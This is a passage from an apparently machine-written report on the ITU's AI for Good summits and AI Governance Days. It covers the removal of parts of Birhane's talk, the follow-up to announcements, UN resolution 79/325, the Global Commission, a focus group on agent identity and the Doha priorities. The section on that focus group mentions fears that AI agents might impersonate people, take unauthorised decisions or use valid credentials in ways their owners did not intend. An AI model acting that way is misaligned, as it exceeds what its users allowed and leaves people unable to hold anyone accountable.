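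Birhane told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the organisers offered her an informal on-stage conversation instead (Goudarzi, 2025, *AI for good, with caveats*). She refused, and they went through the slides together. She removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and dropped a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data. She insisted on keeping a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers told her to remove it or add hundreds of other logos so that it did not single out those companies. They then said she could not speak, but changed their minds about ten minutes later, and she gave the talk with the slide included.

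The outlet Geneva Solutions also covered the dispute, and Jefford (2025) summarised it in *Daily Brief*. When Coda Story asked the ITU for a response, it said speakers were free to give their "personal viewpoints" on technology's place in society. It did not deny asking for the cuts. Birhane told Coda Story that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologised.

The press accounts depend on Birhane for what happened backstage. She published both versions of her slides, which show what changed but not who asked for it. Still, the ITU could easily have denied the story but didn't, so her account is probably broadly right. The organisers may have wanted to avoid offending a member state or the companies, but they have not given a reason. None of these accounts mentions Lamanauskas, and there is no evidence that he knew about the request.

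Birhane also counted 82 speakers on the summit's main stage, of whom 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. She concluded that the technology industry largely decides what "good" means at the summit. Her count excludes the governance round tables, where officials were far more numerous, and a speaker's employer doesn't determine what the speaker will say. But it does show that a meeting can include every group and still give one of them many more speakers on the main stage.

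A similar complaint came up in July 2026, when the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission under Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. In Freedom Forum's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, more than 45 organisations and individuals raised the commission's apparent lack of meaningful civil society and academic representation. They asked for seats on the commission and a regular way to contribute to its work. But they thanked the co-chairs of that week's UN Global Dialogue, and the UN bodies behind it, including the ITU, for their efforts to include such groups.

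## What the meetings produced

The ITU's meetings in Geneva produced reports but no binding commitments on AI. Most of what Lamanauskas announced in 2024 existed in some form two years later, though there is little evidence of what difference it made. The General Assembly timed its first Dialogue to coincide with the summit. Beyond that, there is no public evidence that the governance days influenced the larger decisions that followed.

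### The reports and conclusions

People at the 2023 summit proposed a registry of AI applications and a global observatory, but neither got beyond the proposal stage there. The ITU's *Statement on the closing of the 2023 AI for Good Global Summit* (2023) lists them alongside other ideas, such as new institutions and a bigger role for existing ones. The ITU wanted a feasibility analysis and offered help from the working group it led with UNESCO.

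There is no sign that anyone built the registry. The ITU's closest equivalent, the UN AI Resource Hub, covers the UN's own projects, while the proposal was for a registry of new AI applications in general. The UN's scientific panel on AI does some of what an observatory might do, but the General Assembly created it, and nothing beyond that similarity links it to the 2023 proposal.

ITU's *AI Governance Day 2024 Report* (2024) is still free to download. In his summary of it, Scholl wrote that regulators were turning abstract principles into specific rules, but that most countries still had no AI law. He suggested that they draw on the UN's existing work, much as Lamanauskas had on stage. Participants debated whether open-source models help innovation and transparency enough to justify the difficulty of governing them.

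The report's most practical part is probably its list of national and international AI initiatives, which runs to the end of May 2024. It soon became outdated. One of Scholl's main examples was the US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

In 2025 the two co-chairs presented their conclusions in short speeches, which Digital Watch transcribed. Al Mesmar made five points and Bouverot three, with some overlap. The last column below lists the most closely related ITU work, mainly from the agency's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General sent to its Council in March 2026.

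| Conclusion in 2025 | Whose | Related ITU work by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make countries readier for AI through advice, training and money | Al Mesmar | A course on AI governance, which began in October 2025 with participants from 33 countries |
| Govern AI within each sector and involve the people affected | Al Mesmar | Initiatives on health, food and natural hazards |
| Develop practical tools and technical standards | Both | New standards, and a testing system for foundation models |
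| Govern computing power and large foundation models | Al Mesmar | A shared platform that offers researchers computing power |
| Make policy frameworks compatible | Al Mesmar | Help in running the UN Global Dialogue |
| Include all countries, scientists and civil society | Bouverot | Help in running the UN Global Dialogue |
| Reduce AI's environmental footprint | Bouverot | A standard for assessing it, and a group on AI and energy |

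The ITU's work fairly closely matches what the co-chairs called for, except on computing power, where the ITU offers access but no governance. This is weak evidence that the co-chairs changed anything, because the ITU was already training people and writing standards before they spoke. Neither co-chair set a deadline or said who should do what.

The follow-up on the environment is the easiest to see. One of the ITU's study groups set up the group on energy in October 2026, according to the ITU's *Focus Group on AI + Energy (FG-AIEnergy)*. O'Grady (2026) reports in *ITU and COP31 launch effort to advance climate-conscious AI* that the ITU also launched a pledge on AI and climate with the presidency of the COP31 climate conference. But Bouverot's example of success, a coalition for sustainable AI that had grown from about 90 partners to nearly 200, began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025,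 five months before the Geneva meeting.

The ITU's longer publication from that year, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), must have come out after August, since it quotes a General Assembly resolution from that month. Its chapter on 2026 opens with the UN Global Dialogue, so the ITU was soon presenting the General Assembly's meeting as the next step, rather than another of its own.

### What became of the 2024 announcements

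Lamanauskas ended the first governance day by listing what the ITU was doing or about to do. The easiest item to verify is the flagship report with the United Nations University, which exists and is titled *Unlocking AI's Potential to Serve Humanity*. The ITU describes it as an overview of the AI for Good platform and its role in bringing experts together, so the report is largely about the ITU's own programme.

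The standards are harder to track. In 2024 Lamanauskas counted 220, of which about 100 were finished. By March 2026 the ITU counted over 470 "AI standards and related publications", again including drafts. The number more than doubled, but the category may have widened, and the ITU didn't say how many were finished. It did credit its multimedia study group with more than 150 AI-related recommendations, the ITU's word for standards. If those are all finished, the number of finished standards has grown well past the 100 of 2024.

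The governance day contributed little to the ITU's standards work beyond publicity. The ITU's study groups write standards all year, and Lamanauskas was reporting on what they had done.

In March 2025, the ITU adopted F.748.44, a standard for benchmarking foundation models, which include the most capable AI systems, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is leading the effort to turn it into a testing system, and an international initiative to develop it was launched at the 2026 summit. A shared benchmart could help a small country's regulator compare models without designing its own tests. As Stokel-Walker points out, it also gives whoever writes it a lot of influence over what counts as safe.

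Lamanauskas also promised closer cooperation with ISO and the IEC, the two other main international standards bodies. This led to the AI Standards Exchange Database, which opened at the 2025 summit. Wilhelm (2025) reported in *AI Policy Corner* that it held over 700 standards, which users could search by industry, issuing body, type of AI use and stage of development. It had over 800 entries by March 2026. The database makes standards easier to find, but companies such as Infosys still have to reconcile the standards' requirements on their own. The three organisations also scheduled a standards summit in South Korea for December 2025 (ITU, 2025).

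The first result on deepfakes was a session at the 2024 summit on detection and watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that others can recognise it). A year later, in the closing speech that Digital Watch transcribed, Bogdan-Martin presented two sets of technical and policy resources that the ITU had developed with ISO, the IEC and others. The AI for Good website offers a technical paper on the subject. There is no evidence that a social media platform or an AI company has changed its practice because of this work.

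The last announcement was the AI for Good Impact Initiative, due to start the day after the governance day. It organises regional events, and through it the ITU runs the AI Skills Coalition. In March 2026 the ITU was still planning, with Google.org and the i.am Angel Foundation, to train secondary-school teachers and set up AI clubs for pupils aged 10 to 18 in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. It was also asking its Council for more money for AI. The ITU mostly reports how many activities it runs. Figures on how many people finished the training and what they did with it would be more useful.

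### The General Assembly's resolution

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the UN Global Dialogue and the scientific panel. Clause 6, which the ITU quotes in its annual report, scheduled the first Dialogue back-to-back with the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026. The second will take place alongside a UN science and technology forum in New York in 2027.

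The summit affected the resolution in one way. Ministers and AI specialists already went to Geneva for it each year, which made it a convenient place to start. The clause names the summit but not the governance days, and convenience isn't evidence that anything people said there influenced governments.

The timing also counts against the 2025 governance day as the source of the idea, because governments had already agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to hold a dialogue on AI governance. The 2024 governance day is a slightly better candidate, since it took place while they were negotiating the Compact and Lamanauskas's working group had offered them its paper, but nobody has published evidence that they got the idea from either the event or the paper.

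By 2026, the ITU had announced that the policy sessions at its summit would in turn build on the Dialogue's work.

### The commission and the group on AI agents

The AI for Good Global Commission, which first met at the 2026 summit, has a clearer link to the earlier meetings. The commission says it draws on the summits and on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010 to promote internet access. Again, it credits the summits in general rather than the governance days.

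Stokel-Walker reports that the commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. The US and Chinese governments are absent. The commission aims to widen access to AI and build trust in it, but has no power to make rules. He notes that a quarter of the world's population is still offline after 15 years of the Broadband Commission. That is a harsh test for an advocacy body, since many people would have come online without it and nobody knows how many more did because of its work. The new commission will be just as hard to assess unless it sets targets that depend on its members, such as money they promise to spend.

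On 9 July 2026, during the summit, the ITU also announced a focus group on how people and AI agents can identify and trust one another (CADE, *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents*, 2026). AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision. Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that the ITU was worried these agents might impersonate people or take unauthorised decisions.

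Suppose an AI agent tries to buy a plane ticket. The airline needs to know who the agent is acting for, whether that person allowed this purchase, and whether the permission still holds. The ITU explains in the group's terms of reference that existing identity systems were designed mainly for people and unchanging services. They don't deal well with agents that pass tasks to other agents, or whose permission should depend on how they behave.

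The group will write common definitions, technical designs and a plan for future standards, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN standards body opens a working group* (2026). It reports to the ITU's study group on security and scheduled its first meeting for November 2026 in Paris. The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) explains that standards would come later, since a focus group does the preparatory work for them.

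This work could be quite useful for safety, because it's hard to hold anyone responsible for an agent that nobody can identify. It would help less with an agent that uses valid credentials in ways its owner didn't intend. No source connects the group to the governance days, and companies deploying agents would have needed something like this work anyway.

### What Doha decided on AI

The Plenipotentiary Conference that elected Lamanauskas's successor also set the ITU's priorities for the next four years. The 179 participating states reached consensus on them, including on AI, according to Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). They agreed to expand the agency's work on AI, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). The priorities include more technical training in developing countries and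 AI standards for security and interoperability, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

It is less clear whether the ITU may keep working on AI governance. Its main mandate on AI is Resolution 214, which the 2022 conference adopted. Before Doha, the United States proposed to bar the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, as the consultant Anthony Rutkowski explained in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. The United States also wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" throughout the resolution with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. This was a big change of position, since the original resolution grew partly out of a proposal by the United States and Canada. Rutkowski called the five other proposals, from African, Arab and European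 states among others, modest.

Taken literally, the American text would have ruled out another AI Governance Day. News accounts of the conference don't mention what happened to the text, and the ITU lets only authorised users read the provisional Final Acts. The full American version probably failed, since governments agreed to expand the ITU's AI work. But they announced technical standards and training as the priorities, and even a ban on governance work might have allowed those. Nothing published about Doha credits the governance days with any of this.

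### What outsiders concluded

Pria Chetty, who directs the think tank Research ICT Africa, left the 2025 summit worried that AI safety depends on companies' voluntary promises, which she called "a precarious foundation" in *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit*. She accepted that standards make rules easier to apply but argued that they can't replace regulation. A system may pass every test in a controlled setting and then fail when real users do something unexpected.

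Her ten recommendations included mandatory safety tests before companies release generative models, with independent national institutes to oversee safeguards. She also called for companies to publish how they manage risks and for an international effort to define unacceptable risks.

Lamanauskas in effect answered a year later, on a panel at the 2026 summit. Stokel-Walker reports him saying that genuinely binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate, which left "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that reach users everywhere. This goes further than his 2024 argument that governments should not wait for treaties. If he is right, a forum for standards and training is about the best the ITU can offer. But most of Chetty's proposals don't need a treaty, because a national parliament can require safety tests on its own, and the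 ITU could help by providing a good test.

Wilhelm, a doctoral student at Purdue University writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was more positive about the same summit. He considered the standards database a step towards a more unified approach, and described new tools for UN staff and a report on 729 UN projects. He wrote less than a month after the summit, too early to know whether anyone would use the database, tools or report.

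In 2026 the digital rights group Access Now organised a rival event called "Not AI for Good". Its senior humanitarian officer, Giulio Coppi, told Stokel-Walker that the UN Global Dialogue had warned of humanitarian risks, while the summit had listened to "what the industry say 'good' means". Richardson, who attended the summit, also described it as mainly a chance for companies, academics and countries to show off their applications. In the ITU's defence, the summit began as a showcase, and a showcase can help a health ministry find a useful tool. But this does little to defend the commission, which is supposed to guide policy and has no obvious need for product demonstrations.

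The UN Global Dialogue has its own critics. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared the statements governments made there. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to rest on international human rights law. Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Governments also said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security. Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns thought access to the technology was the subject most likely to produce commitments.

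This is awkward for the ITU's first governance day, where Lamanauskas had named ethics and human rights first among the themes that emerged. Participants can agree on such a theme when nobody has to sign anything. The three scholars still saw some value in a forum without binding texts. Earlier talks on AI governance had mostly taken place in smaller groups such as the G7, and the Dialogue lets all governments compare their approaches and perhaps make them compatible.

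*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026), published six months before the first session, provides a stricter test. It proposed six products, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI and a mechanism for making regulations compatible, and warned against two days of scripted national statements. The first session is not known to have adopted any of the six, but the Center expected the work to take two sessions, and the second is due in New York in May 2027.
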